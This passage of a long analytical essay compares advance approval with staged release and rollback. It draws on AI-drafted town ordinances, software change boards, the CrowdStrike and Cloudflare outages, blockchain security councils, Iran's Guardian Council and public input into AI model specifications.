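His evidence mostly concerns algorithms that make predictions about individuals, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Reviewing a draft ordinance is easier in some respects, since the reviewer can look up a district in the zoning code but has no way to check what a defendant will do. A city that can barely staff its legal work would also struggle to run a study before using a chatbot. But a small city could use evidence from a larger one that has the same review procedure, as long as its reviewers have similar knowledge and time.

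### Twice the output at the same revert rate

Software teams have more experience with large volumes of machine-written text and keep better records of mistakes. In a July 2026 study of 802 developers, He and colleagues found that output doubled while the revert rate, the share of changes that developers later undid, stayed flat. This counts against the prediction that quality must fall as output rises.

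When a team makes more changes, a flat revert rate still means more mistakes in total. A team that goes from 100 changes a month to 200 and keeps undoing 2% of them will undo 4 a month instead of 2. Its reviewers will also spend twice as long reviewing unless they spend less time on each change, and the revert rate alone can't show which happened.

It also counts only the faults that somebody noticed and chose to fix by undoing the change. A faulty program often crashes or fails a test, but a town can keep collecting the wrong fee without noticing. Kingsland's council rescinded one ordinance after an outsider complained, and a journalist's question revealed the error in the water fees. A low repeal rate would therefore be weaker evidence of good rules than a low revert rate is of good software.

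### Disclosure

The simplest remedy is to tell the approver that AI wrote the draft. Kingsland's council did not know this when it voted, and the city has no written policy on AI. If the draft had been labeled, the member who praised its unknown author might have asked which specialist had checked the text.

Under Washington State's guidance, officials should label AI-generated documents, but HeraldNet's *Everett officials, among others in WA, using ChatGPT for government work* (2025) reports that none of the city records its reporters reviewed had such a label. The mayor of Bellingham, whose office had used ChatGPT for a letter supporting a grant application, thought labels would eventually be unnecessary because AI was becoming so common.

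She has a point about the bare label, because if every draft has one, it no longer helps an approver decide which drafts to read closely. The physicians in Pakistan also knew that their advice came from ChatGPT, and many followed it anyway. A more useful disclosure would include the prompt, the source text and a comparison between the model's draft and the final one. In Kingsland, this would have shown the council that the rules came from DeKalb and that nobody had chosen the water fees before ChatGPT proposed them. It would also give Dooling's litigants evidence they could use.

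### A reason for every number

A council could require the proposer to give a source and a responsible person for each number in a draft. For the water ordinance, the list might have looked like this:

| Provision | Reason | Who confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| $25 registration fee, every year | Cost of keeping the register | Water superintendent |
| $50 inspection fee | None given | Nobody |

Gaddy would have had to confirm the first line and would presumably have corrected it. The second line would have shown the council a gap that is invisible in polished legal prose. The list could also cover powers and defined terms, such as zoning district names.

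A language model can invent a plausible reason for any figure, so the written reason is less useful than the name beside it. The person named should know the subject and be willing to answer questions at the meeting. Preparing a list of figures, reasons and names takes time, and a long ordinance could require dozens of entries. A council could limit the list to figures that cost people money, restrict what they may do or differ from the text that the drafter copied.

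Such a list would also direct the approver's attention, and the fishery ballots showed that reviewers respond strongly to what a summary shows them. The proposer should therefore not decide alone which provisions go on the list.

### Planted errors

A city can test whether reviewers detect mistakes by inserting some on purpose. Suppose an official plants 20 errors in a set of drafts, such as a district that does not exist or a fee ten times too high, and the reviewers find 12. Their detection rate is 60 per cent, but with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 81 per cent.

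The test can also give a rough estimate of how many genuine errors remain. If the reviewers found 6 genuine errors along with the 12 planted ones, and both kinds are equally hard to find, there were probably about 10 genuine errors in all, so about 4 remain. Genuine errors may well be harder to find, because whoever plants an error knows that it is one, and in that case the estimate is too low.

Planting errors may itself make reviewers more careful. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in images that resembled X-rayed luggage. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. Airport screening systems insert false images of weapons partly for this reason. If most machine-drafted ordinances are sound, reviewers face the same difficulty, and better drafts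 could make them less likely to notice the remaining faults.

The official must record every planted error and remove them all before the vote, since a forgotten one would become law. The test is therefore better suited to staff review than to a public council meeting. It is also a poor measure of whether reviewers notice procedural faults. A reviewer could find every wrong fee in the drafts and still not ask whether the city had held a hearing.

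### Caps on volume

A cap can limit proposals to the number the approver has time to review carefully. If reviewing an ordinance takes two hours and staff have six hours before each meeting, the council could accept three ordinances per meeting and postpone the rest. A drafter who produces ten ordinances in an afternoon would then have to choose the three that matter most.

Proposers can get around a cap on the number of ordinances by making each one longer. Spell's water package already combined an ordinance, a fee resolution and a guide. A page limit would encourage dense drafting, so it might be better to cap the number of new duties, fees and powers, which the list of reasons would already provide. The council would need an exception for emergencies, with the limits described earlier.

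A cap also delays good rules. Kingsland had no standards for data centres in December 2025, and waiting for a later meeting could have left it without any when Tovey applied. The council could have stopped accepting applications while it worked on the text, as DeKalb did. The council did this in May, after adopting and rescinding an ordinance.

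## Advance approval compared with staged release and rollback

A group can also control a change after deciding on it. In a staged release, the group applies the change to a small part of the system, watches for trouble, and extends it only if nothing breaks. If something does break, the group restores the previous version, which is called a rollback. Software operators have used both methods for years, and they disagree about how much advance approval is still worth having.

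The traditional form of approval is the change advisory board, a committee from outside the team that wrote the change. It reviews a written request, usually at a regular meeting, and decides whether to allow the change. In peer review, a colleague of the author reads the change, often within hours. Automated tests run the changed program on prepared inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. The board is the closest of these to an approval gate, because a colleague on the same team isn't an outside authority.

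### What the surveys of software teams found

The best-known evidence on these boards comes from DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research programme now owned by Google Cloud. Its leaders, Nicole Forsgren and Jez Humble, published early results with Gene Kim in the 2018 book *Accelerate*. In a passage quoted by Kosli, a software vendor, they report that teams with external approval took longer to release finished code, released less often and took longer to restore service after a failure. External approval had no correlation with the change fail rate, the share of changes that degrade a service and need a repair.

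DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019) examined approval again, using a survey of almost 1,000 people who worked in or near software. DORA advertised the survey through email lists and social media and asked people to share it. Respondents rated statements about how their organisation worked and estimated their own results, such as how often changes failed. DORA then grouped them into low, medium, high and elite performers. Respondents whose organisation required an outside body or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with a lower change fail rate.

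It did find support for a way in which approval could make failures worse. When approval is slow, teams save up changes and release them together. If 2 per cent of changes are faulty, a release of twenty has a 33 per cent chance of containing at least one fault (1 − 0.98²⁰). The number of faults is the same in the long run, but after a failure the team has to work out which of the twenty changes caused it, and a rollback removes the good changes too.

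Some of the delay may come from confusion about the approval process rather than from approval itself. Respondents who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be elite performers.

### Why the surveys do not settle the cause

DORA concludes that organisations should move away from external approval, but a survey taken at one moment can't show that approval boards make teams slow. DORA notes that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals, in which case the poor performance came before the board.

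Old, tangled systems could also make teams more likely both to have a board and to perform badly. Suppose 100 teams run old systems and 100 run modern ones. Of the teams with old systems, 80 have a board, compared with 20 of the teams with modern systems. Whether or not they have a board, 24 per cent of teams with old systems and 4 per cent of teams with modern systems are low performers. Altogether, 20 of the 100 teams with a board would be low performers, compared with 8 of the 100 without. Teams with a board would be 2.5 times as likely to perform badly, close to DORA's figure, even though the boards in this example have no effect. DORA controlled for industry, company size and experience, but these would not fully account for the age of a system.

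The finding about failures has a different weakness. Respondents placed their change fail rate in one of six bands, the lowest being 0 to 15 per cent. The typical elite, high and medium performers were all in this band. A board that cut failures from 14 per cent to 3 would therefore not have changed a respondent's answer. The rate also counts a brief slowdown and a day-long outage as one failure each, so the survey could not detect the benefit of a board that prevented only the worst failures.

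Other evidence agrees with DORA's but has similar limits. Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports that, in a separate survey, sending every change to a board regardless of risk did not correlate with availability or failure rates, although effective change management as a whole correlated strongly with availability. In a study of about a million changes at financial firms by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, boards approved more than 90 per cent of major changes, and some firms' boards rejected none in 2019, according to High Scalability's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023). As with the voting changes, a low refusal rate alone does not show that the boards were careless. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* adds that the regulator linked successful changes to frequent releases and automated infrastructure.

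In June 2026, DORA's advice was still based on the 2019 survey, which predates the surge in machine-written code. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends peer review and automated tests for individual changes, with closer scrutiny of risky ones. The board would help teams coordinate and would advise on major decisions, such as whether to accept more risk for an earlier launch.

### CrowdStrike's twenty-first field

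CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that looks for signs of attack on companies' computers. Part of it runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike tested new versions of the program extensively, then released them to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike released detection rules, which describe the behaviour Falcon should look for, without these stages so that customers would quickly get protection against new attacks.

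In February 2024, a new version of Falcon introduced a type of rule with 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), nobody noticed for almost five months because all the test rules had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches any value, so the program never looked for the missing one. The new type passed a stress test in March, and the first four rules that used it, also with wildcards, worked as expected.

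On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which set a real condition in the twenty-first field. An automated validator checked the rule against the written definition of its type, which listed 21 fields, and passed it. On customers' computers, Falcon tried to read a twenty-first value, read past the end of its data and crashed Windows. The tool for writing rules used the same definition, so the validator could not detect the mismatch between the definition and Falcon.

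According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company had trusted the validator, the March test and the earlier successful releases. But none of these had tested the faulty part, just as the fishery's dry runs never executed the dormant branch of a law.

CrowdStrike withdrew the rules after 78 minutes. By then they had affected about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). This was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many of them ran critical services. Withdrawing the rules did not restore computers that had already crashed. Somebody had to start each one in safe mode and delete the rule file, according to GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices, Microsoft collaborates with Amazon and Google*, and airlines were still recovering a day later. By 29 July, about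 99 per cent of Falcon's Windows installations were back online.

CrowdStrike corrected the number of values and made Falcon check that a value exists before reading it. The validator now rejects rules that use more fields than the program supplies, and the tests put a real condition in every field. Every new rule also goes through its own tests and a staged release, and customers can choose when and where to install it. Two outside companies began reviewing the code and the release process.

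Most of these repairs deal with the fault that CrowdStrike had just found, while staged release also limits the damage from faults nobody has thought of. If the company had first sent the rules to 1 per cent of the affected computers, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million, provided it noticed the crashes before sending the rules to the rest. A crashed computer can't send an error report, so the company would have needed to treat a lack of reports as a warning.

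### Cloudflare's oversized file

Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for many websites. One of its products estimates whether a visitor is a person or a bot, using a machine learning model that reads a list of traits from a file. A database query produced a new version of this file every five minutes, too often for any committee to approve each one, and Cloudflare's systems sent every version to all the machines on the network.

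Cloudflare (2025) reports that at 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025, engineers changed some database permissions to improve security. A query that generated a file of traits for the traffic-routing software did not specify a database, so under the new permissions it also returned duplicate rows from a second one. The file normally listed about 60 traits, but the new version exceeded the software's limit of 200, and the software crashed instead of rejecting it.

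A board could have reviewed the permissions change, but the change was sensible in itself. To object, a member would have had to know about a carelessly written query in the bot product.

The engineers were introducing the permissions gradually, one part of the database at a time. This did not contain the fault, because the file went to the whole network whichever part the query had used. The gradual rollout also made the fault harder to understand, because the query sometimes reached an updated part and sometimes an old one. The network failed, recovered and failed again, and the engineers suspected an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosted, happened to fail at the same time. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after customers' traffic began to fail, but the engineers did not stop the bad files until 14:24. They restored an older file by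 14:30, and the remaining services recovered by 17:06, ending Cloudflare's worst outage since 2019.

Staged release works only if each stage confines the change's effects as well as the change itself. The limit of 200 was a kind of invariant, but the software checked it only after distribution and crashed when it was exceeded. Checking the limit before distribution would have kept the previous file in use.

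Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) acknowledges that the company already released software in stages with automatic rollback, while configuration changes, which alter the settings the software follows, reached the whole network within seconds. CrowdStrike had made the same distinction between programs and rules. At both companies, a file of rules or settings did as much damage as a faulty program could have.

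Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December, before it had finished the repairs. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers were gradually releasing protection against a newly discovered security flaw when they found that an internal testing tool could not handle the change. They turned the tool off with a kill switch, which took effect everywhere within seconds. Nobody had used the switch on that kind of rule before, and it exposed a programming error that had existed for many years. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28 per cent of Cloudflare's web traffic. Switching something off is also a change, so operators need to test their emergency switches and rollbacks before relying on them.

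In May 2026, Cloudflare announced that it had finished the work that would have prevented both outages. Most internal configuration changes now go out in stages, with monitoring and automatic rollback. If a program can't read a new file, it keeps using the last good one. AI tools also check all code against the company's written standards, and a person must review any possible violations they flag. By Cloudflare's own assessment, the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic.

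Staged release has drawbacks too. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* argues that staging every configuration change slows development and makes little sense for smaller companies. Staging also delays the benefits of a change. If a release has four stages of a day each, the last group waits three days for protection that the first group already has.

### When approval is worth the wait

Suppose a bad rule would do an amount of harm F if it applied to everyone until somebody noticed and repealed it. A staged release first applies the rule to a fraction s of the people, and there is a probability q that this first stage reveals the fault. If the harm is proportional to the number of people affected, the expected harm from a bad rule is:

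```
F × [ q·s + (1 − q) ]
```

If the first stage reveals the fault, only the fraction s suffers. Otherwise the rule spreads and does its full harm. For a first stage of 1 per cent, the results are:

| Chance that the first stage reveals the fault | Expected harm, as a share of F |
|---|---|
| 95% | 6% |
| 50% | 51% |
| 10% | 90% |

The chance of detection affects expected harm much more than the size of the first stage does. With a 95 per cent chance of detection, halving the first stage from 1 to 0.5 per cent reduces the expected harm only from 6.0 to 5.5 per cent of F.

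An approver is worth adding if the part of this remaining harm it prevents exceeds the benefit lost through delay. Suppose one proposal in ten is bad, the approver catches 80 per cent of the bad ones, and the review delays every good rule by a week. Per proposal, approval then prevents 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 of the remaining harm and loses 0.9 of a week's benefit. Approval is worthwhile if the remaining harm exceeds 0.9/0.08, or about 11, weeks of a good rule's benefit. If F equals 100 weeks of benefit, a 95 per cent chance of detection leaves 6 weeks' worth of harm, so the group should start the trial without waiting for approval. If the chance of detection is only 10 per cent, 90 weeks' worth of harm remains and the group should wait. The threshold is higher if the approver also rejects some good rules.

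A trial is unlikely to detect harm that appears slowly or rarely. If a rule causes an accident once in 1,000 uses, there is about a 90 per cent chance that a trial of 100 uses will produce none. The group would need about 3,000 uses for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

Detection can also fail when harm is immediate but falls on people who can't object. If a law removes an agent from the fishery, that agent leaves the game and cannot propose a repeal. A voter who gives up because officials moved the polling place may never tell anyone, and also loses the chance to vote against those officials. A trial that relies on complaints would look successful in both cases. An approver can ask in advance who would be harmed and whether anybody would hear from them.

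Even if everyone notices a harmful rule at once, a rollback removes the rule but not the irreversible harm it has already done. The attacker at Beanstalk took the money in one transaction. Harm in such a case is not proportional to the number of people affected, since a single user in a small first stage could have emptied the accounts. If a rule could kill people, a group should not accept even a few deaths to find out whether it does.

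Advance approval doesn't help if the approver can't foresee the harm. CrowdStrike's validator, for example, checked the faulty rule before release and passed it. If a new rule could do irreversible harm that nobody can predict well, the safest choice may be to keep the old rule.

An approver can also approve a trial instead of a permanent rule. The approver would decide beforehand who takes part, how long the trial lasts, what to measure and which result would end it. The approver then only needs to be confident that the trial is safe, which is easier than judging the rule's effects on everyone. The new rule should lapse at the end of the trial unless the approver extends it. Otherwise it could become permanent because nobody made a second decision.

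### A booking rule and a meeting exception

Suppose the agents in the two-room building propose a rule that lets any agent book a room for fifteen minutes. The likely harm is longer waits for other agents. An approver would add little except delay, because the system can measure the waits within a day, the affected agents can complain, and cancelling the bookings restores the old arrangement. The group could instead introduce bookings in room 1 for a week and end the trial early if the average wait in the building rises by more than a fifth.

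Even this trial could mislead, because agents can move between the rooms. Suppose the average wait was four minutes in both rooms before the trial. With bookings, it falls to two minutes in room 1, but agents without a booking go to room 2, where it rises to six. Comparing the two rooms would suggest that bookings cut waiting by two thirds, yet if both rooms serve the same number of agents, the overall average is still four minutes. The group should therefore compare the average wait across the whole building before and during the trial.

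The group can't trial the unlimited exception to the capacity rule for meetings in this way. If the limit exists because of the fire exits, the harm occurs only in a fire. If the building has a serious fire once in 100 years on average, a one-month trial has about a 1 in 1,200 chance of including one. The trial would almost certainly end with satisfied agents and no accidents, and the group would learn nothing about fire safety. If there were a fire, people could die in the overcrowded room, and restoring the limit would not help them.

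This exception needs advance approval from someone who understands the exits. An evacuation drill or a dry run could inform the decision without exposing anyone to a real fire. Once the approver has set a safe limit, staged release could still help with the exception's other effects, such as noise.

### Different rules for different people

During a trial, a rule applies to some people and not others. A software user may not mind getting a new feature a week late, but norms can carry penalties. If a trial lowers the limit only in room 1, an agent there could receive a violation for something permitted in room 2. People usually expect the same conduct to have the same consequences, and those in the trial may not have agreed to be treated differently.

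A staged release puts some people under a rule that others don't yet face. Few people object when towns have different rules, but residents can vote for their town's council, while an authority may assign people to a trial without asking them. However, applying an untested rule to everyone treats people equally only in that everyone bears the risk. A short trial with a clear end is easier to defend if the group also cancels any penalties when it rejects the rule.

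The choice of the first group matters more when trials are frequent. Cloudflare releases new software to its own employees first and then to customers who use the free service. This order makes sense because the company bears some of the risk itself and paying customers probably lose more in an outage. But free customers then encounter more of the faults so that everyone else can get tested software. A government that followed this pattern would test its rules on the people with the least influence.

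Rotating which group tries new rules first spreads the burden. Suppose a town has ten districts and holds 20 trials a year, of which two turn out to be harmful. If the same district always goes first, its residents live under two harmful rules every year. If the districts take turns, each gets one every five years on average. The total harm is the same, but residents of every district now have to keep up with changing rules.

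Asking for volunteers would remove much of the unfairness, but it would also distort the result. The agents who expect to gain most from booking a room would sign up first, so the rule would look better than it is.

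## Who appoints, overrules and replaces the approver

Morris-Martin and colleagues gave their Oracle a list of revisions to refuse, but described no way for the agents to edit the list, appeal a refusal or replace the Oracle. A group that is subject to an approval gate for years will eventually need all three powers, because approvers make mistakes and criteria go out of date. But each power can also help the group get around the gate.

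### Choosing the approver

If the eight agents in the two-room building elect their own fire officer and all find the capacity limit a nuisance, they will probably elect somebody who agrees with them. If the fire service appoints the officer instead, the officer is more independent, but the agents can do nothing about a bad one.

Under the constitution of Horizen, a blockchain project, token holders vote to appoint and remove the members of the Special Council that reviews their proposals. The council checks every proposal the token holders have approved against the project's mission, its constitution and the law. A majority that wants a doubtful proposal to pass can therefore replace council members first, though this takes an extra vote that everyone can see.

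Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions for users of the Ethereum blockchain, staggers elections to its twelve-member Security Council. The Arbitrum Foundation's *AIP 6* describes elections for six of the seats every six months. Holders of Arbitrum's ARB token elect the council and vote on the network's rules. The council can change the network's core programs immediately if nine members sign, but most changes that token holders adopt don't need its signature, so it is more an emergency authority than a gate. In the most recent spring election, voting ran from 12 April to 3 May 2026, according to BeInCrypto's *ArbitrumDAO Sends ARB Price Soaring With New Security Council Election* (2026).

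A bloc that won all six seats in one election could block any emergency action, because four refusals are enough. To take emergency action itself, it would have to win at least three more seats six months later. The Arbitrum Foundation's documentation also says that no more than three members should come from one organisation, so the other nine can act without them.

Optimism, a similar network, comes closer to having an approval gate. In 2025, a change to its core programs needed signatures from both the Optimism Foundation and ten of the thirteen members of a Security Council. The council also held emergency powers over withdrawals and delegated some of them to the foundation to allow a quick response.

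### Who may change the criteria

Suppose the Oracle's list forbids deleting the capacity rule, and the agents can edit the list by simple majority. A majority can then remove that entry and delete the rule, so the gate delays the deletion by only one vote. If nobody can edit the list, the old limit stays even after the owner builds two new fire exits. Giving a second approver control of the list doesn't solve the problem, because somebody then has to write the second approver's criteria.

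This regress has no natural end. In practice, groups make the criteria harder to change than ordinary rules, or give themselves some other way to correct the approver:

| Remedy | What it can correct | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Separate amendment rules | Outdated criteria | The threshold is so low that it protects nothing, or so high that nobody can reach it |
| Supermajority override | One wrong refusal | The voters all share the mistake that the approver caught |
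| Fixed terms | A poor approver, without proof of misconduct | The same patron keeps reappointing the same person |
| Appeal to a third body | A deadlock | The third body depends on one of the two sides |
| Published reasons | Mistakes that outsiders can recognise | Nobody has to act on the criticism |

A higher threshold helps most when voters make different mistakes. Suppose each of the eight agents has a 60 per cent chance of wrongly supporting a change to the list, independently of the others. The change passes 59 per cent of the time if it needs five votes, and 11 per cent of the time if it needs seven. But no threshold will stop a mistake that all eight share, such as not knowing about the fire exits. A second vote some months later would be more useful in that case, because somebody might find out in the meantime what the limit is for.

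On Arbitrum, token holders can change the rules for council elections, but not during an election. When the Arbitrum Foundation proposed such changes in 2025, it planned to hold the binding vote only after that September's election. The restriction prevents a losing side from rewriting the rules partway through an election, though a majority can still rewrite them between elections.

Written criteria also leave room for interpretation. ENS, a service that gives blockchain addresses readable names, has a council that can cancel proposals. According to ENS's documentation, the council should do this only in emergencies, such as when a proposal violates the ENS constitution or benefits only an attacker, or in "similar cases". The council therefore partly decides its own criteria. ENS limits the damage by giving the council no power to propose or amend anything, so a mistaken council can only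 keep an old rule in force.

### Deadlock in Iran

Under Iran's constitution, parliament must send every law it passes to the twelve-member Guardian Council. The Supreme Leader, the country's highest political and religious authority, appoints six of the members, all Islamic jurists. Parliament elects the other six, who are lawyers, from candidates nominated by the head of the judiciary, whom the Leader also appoints. The council has ten days to review a law and can take ten more. If it finds a conflict with Islam or the constitution, it sends the law back to parliament. Only the jurists vote on whether a law is compatible with Islam, so a majority of four can block it.

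In the 1980s Iran's Guardian Council repeatedly rejected laws on land reform, labour and foreign trade because it thought they violated rights of property and contract under Islamic law. Parliament considered these laws essential but could not overrule the council. Ayatollah Khomeini, then the Leader, first let a majority of parliament declare a measure necessary, and later required two thirds, but the disputes continued. In 1988 he created the Expediency Council to settle them according to the interests of the state. The revised constitution of 1989 made the Expediency Council permanent.

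The Expediency Council broke some deadlocks. In 1990 it approved a labour law that had been disputed for years. But the Leader appoints its members, and the Guardian Council's six jurists also sit on it, so they help decide appeals against their own refusals. The Expediency Council can also be slow. In 2018 parliament voted to join two international conventions, one against organised crime and one against the financing of terrorism. The Guardian Council objected, and the Expediency Council approved them only in 2025, with conditions.

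Scholars disagree about how the new council changed the system. Asghar Schirazi, in *The Constitution of Iran* (1997), argues that the needs of the state displaced the Islamic law that the Guardian Council was supposed to protect. Said Amir Arjomand, a sociologist, treats the change more as an innovation within Shi'ite law that made public interest a regular basis for legislation. Depending on which criterion one accepts, the new council either corrected a false rejection of the labour law or forced through a false approval.

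The Guardian Council also interprets the constitution, including the parts about its own powers. In 1991 it interpreted its duty to supervise elections as a power to decide who could stand. In 2003 it rejected a bill from President Khatami's government that would have limited this power. The bill had to go to the Council for approval, and the Council could then keep the legislators who had voted for it out of the next parliament. In 2004 it barred about 80 sitting members from running again.

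### Override and appeal

Morris-Martin and colleagues anticipated such deadlocks and called for arbitration between a human approver and the system. How much an arbiter helps depends on whether it tends to make the same mistakes as the approver or the collective. In the earlier example with 1,000 proposals, the approver refused 63 good and 48 bad proposals that the collective had passed. If the collective can override a refusal with the same majority as before, all 111 proposals pass and the gate has no effect.

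Suppose the proposers instead appeal all 111 refusals to a third body that passes 90 per cent of good proposals and 20 per cent of bad ones, independently of the other two. It would restore 57 good rules and 10 bad ones. The appeal is worthwhile unless a bad rule does more than about six times as much harm as a good rule does good. If the third body misses the same faults as the collective and passes 80 per cent of the bad proposals, it restores 38 of them, and the threshold falls to about 1.5 times. If it judges proposals much as the approver does, it would restore few rules of either kind.

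The agents' power to override the fire officer should also depend on why the officer refused. If the officer refuses a booking rule because it seems unfair, the agents know at least as much about fairness, and a two-thirds override is reasonable. If the officer refuses a meeting exception because of the exits, the agents should have to read the reason and wait before they vote again. They should not be able to override the fire code, since it also protects people outside the group.

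### Emergency powers on Arbitrum

Arbitrum's Security Council often acts before token holders can vote. The Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025) reports that the council completed an emergency upgrade in October 2025, about two hours after learning of a flaw. Arbitrum's constitution requires the council to explain afterwards what it did and why, according to the Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action Transparency Report* (2024).

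In April 2026, the council went beyond repairing software and froze about 30,766 ether held on Arbitrum by an attacker who had exploited a service called KelpDAO. According to the foundation's 2026 report under the same title, the council changed a core program so that it could send a transaction in the attacker's name, moved the ether to an address from which only a further decision by Arbitrum's governance could release it, and restored the original program.

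Most people who replied on Arbitrum's forum approved of the freeze, but several asked for published criteria on what justifies such an action, who can request it and how soon a vote must follow. One person pointed out that the same method could move anybody's money. If the council explains its actions only in a report afterwards, users cannot know beforehand which of their own transactions it might reverse.

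The next month the council used its power to protect the voters' authority. An outsider could have exploited a flaw to stop the token holders from carrying out any constitutional change. According to the foundation's May 2026 report, the attack would have had to wait seven days in a queue, and the council blocked it less than three days after learning of the flaw. Without a council, the voters might have lost the procedure they would have needed to repair the damage.

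On 2 October 2026 the council acted against a less specific danger. Citing concern about attacks by AI, it stopped developers from activating new programs written for Stylus, one of Arbitrum's programming systems, but left existing ones running (Chae, 2026, *아비트럼, AI 공격 우려에 스타일러스 신규 활성화 차단*). This ban is close to a new norm, since it applies to everyone until somebody lifts it, and it took effect without a vote.

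Later that month the council froze assets again, about $30 million in ether and ARB from a theft at Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. Nine of the twelve members approved, the minimum needed, according to Brooks (2026), in *Arbitrum's $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks*. Binance then asked the token holders to release the assets. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that by 2 December about 161 million ARB had been cast in favour, more than the 150 million required. The vote was due to close on 4 December, with a delay of at least 18 days to follow. A third authority, a court in Abu Dhabi's financial centre, had also issued an injunction.

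This division of power is sensible, because the council can stop money quickly but can't decide who gets it. But correcting a mistaken freeze would be slow. The council froze the Binance assets on 29 October, and the vote could not release them before 22 December, almost eight weeks later. Binance is a large company that can campaign for votes, while an ordinary user whose account the council froze by mistake might never reach 150 million.

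Arbitrum's council can also make non-emergency changes, which must wait about two weeks. ChainSecurity reviewed a proposal to raise the threshold for these from seven signatures to nine. If each member has an 80 per cent chance of being available, at least seven of the twelve are available 98 per cent of the time, but at least nine are available only 79 per cent of the time. This difference could be serious in an emergency, but non-emergency changes are delayed anyway, so the higher threshold adds protection with little drawback.

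### Removing an approver

Token holders can remove a member of Arbitrum's council before their term ends. According to *Security Council Members*, a guide on the project's forum, votes for removal must equal at least 10 per cent of all votable tokens and make up at least five sixths of the votes cast. If exactly 10 per cent vote for removal, opponents with slightly more than 2 per cent can block it. Nine of the twelve council members can also vote to remove a colleague, so any four can prevent a removal by the council.

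These protective thresholds may be justified, because an approver who could lose the job after one unpopular refusal would probably refuse very little. Regular elections let voters replace a poor member without having to prove wrongdoing. Regular reselection works less well when the same person makes the appointment each time. Guardian Council members serve six-year terms, yet Ahmad Jannati, whom Khomeini first appointed in 1980, was still a member more than forty years later.

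An approver can also lose its power by default. ENS's program automatically revokes the council's veto after two years unless the voters act to keep it. On Optimism, members who showed no activity for 14 weeks could lose their seats, and if fewer than eight remained, control of the council's signature passed to the foundation. These rules prevent absent members from blocking every change, but a transfer would leave the foundation holding both required signatures. A higher authority can also end a gate, as the U.S. Supreme Court did with voting rules in *Shelby County*.

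### AI developers as approvers of public proposals

Some AI companies have asked the public what rules their models should follow, then decided for themselves which suggestions to adopt. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes how the researchers selected statements with support across different opinion groups and trained a model on them. About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's principles. The model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's principles and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics.

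This was an experiment, and Anthropic did not replace the rules for its Claude models with the public's, but in 2024 it added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights. Its own staff wrote the new constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026, and they asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for comments.

OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices. A language model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. This figure may overstate their agreement with the text, because earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced how the model interpreted the text.

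OpenAI then looked for changes that would reduce the disagreements. In one procedure, a model drafted changes and tested whether they brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher drafted them, and a model checked them against the participants' written reasons. The proposals then went through OpenAI's internal review. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary, and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) describe three outcomes:

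| Proposal | Decision | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| State that political content for a broad audience is allowed, whatever the topic or politician | Adopted | It clarified an existing rule |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people | Refused for the time being | Risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | It needed more research and product safeguards |

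OpenAI already agreed in principle with the proposal on erotica, so its deferral was more about timing than about the rule itself. In October 2025 it announced that verified adults would get access that December, then postponed the launch. The participants had no say in either decision.

The participants had little control over the earlier steps either. OpenAI chose the prompts, drafted the proposals and approved them, and did not ask the participants whether the final wording matched what they had meant. In 2026 any employee could propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group of staff from different departments approved the final text, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Members of the public could send comments, some of which led to changes.

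There are good reasons for the developer to decide. It has to answer for the harm its models do, and it can see risks that someone who ranks four answers cannot. A person may reasonably want help with a political message for one neighbour, while the company has to consider what happens if a campaign sends ten million such messages. Nobody elected the 1,000 people in a sample to speak for other users, and a binding vote would impose the majority's view on everyone else. Sepúlveda Coelho (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, found that people disagreed about how strict a model's guardrails should be, and that even those who wanted truthfulness meant different things by it.

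The objection is that people who can only advise are not governing themselves. Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) made this argument about city planning and classed consultation as tokenism if nothing guarantees that officials will act on it. The public cannot overrule OpenAI's reviewers, replace them or appeal to anyone else. Users who dislike the result can switch to another company's model, but an employee whose firm has bought ChatGPT may not have that choice.

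A formally binding vote can also have no effect if it requires a very high turnout. Facebook promised to follow its users' votes on policy changes if 30 per cent of active users took part. In December 2012, about 670,000 people voted, and 88 per cent of them opposed a plan to end such votes. The result would have been binding only if roughly 300 million people had voted, so Facebook went ahead with the plan.

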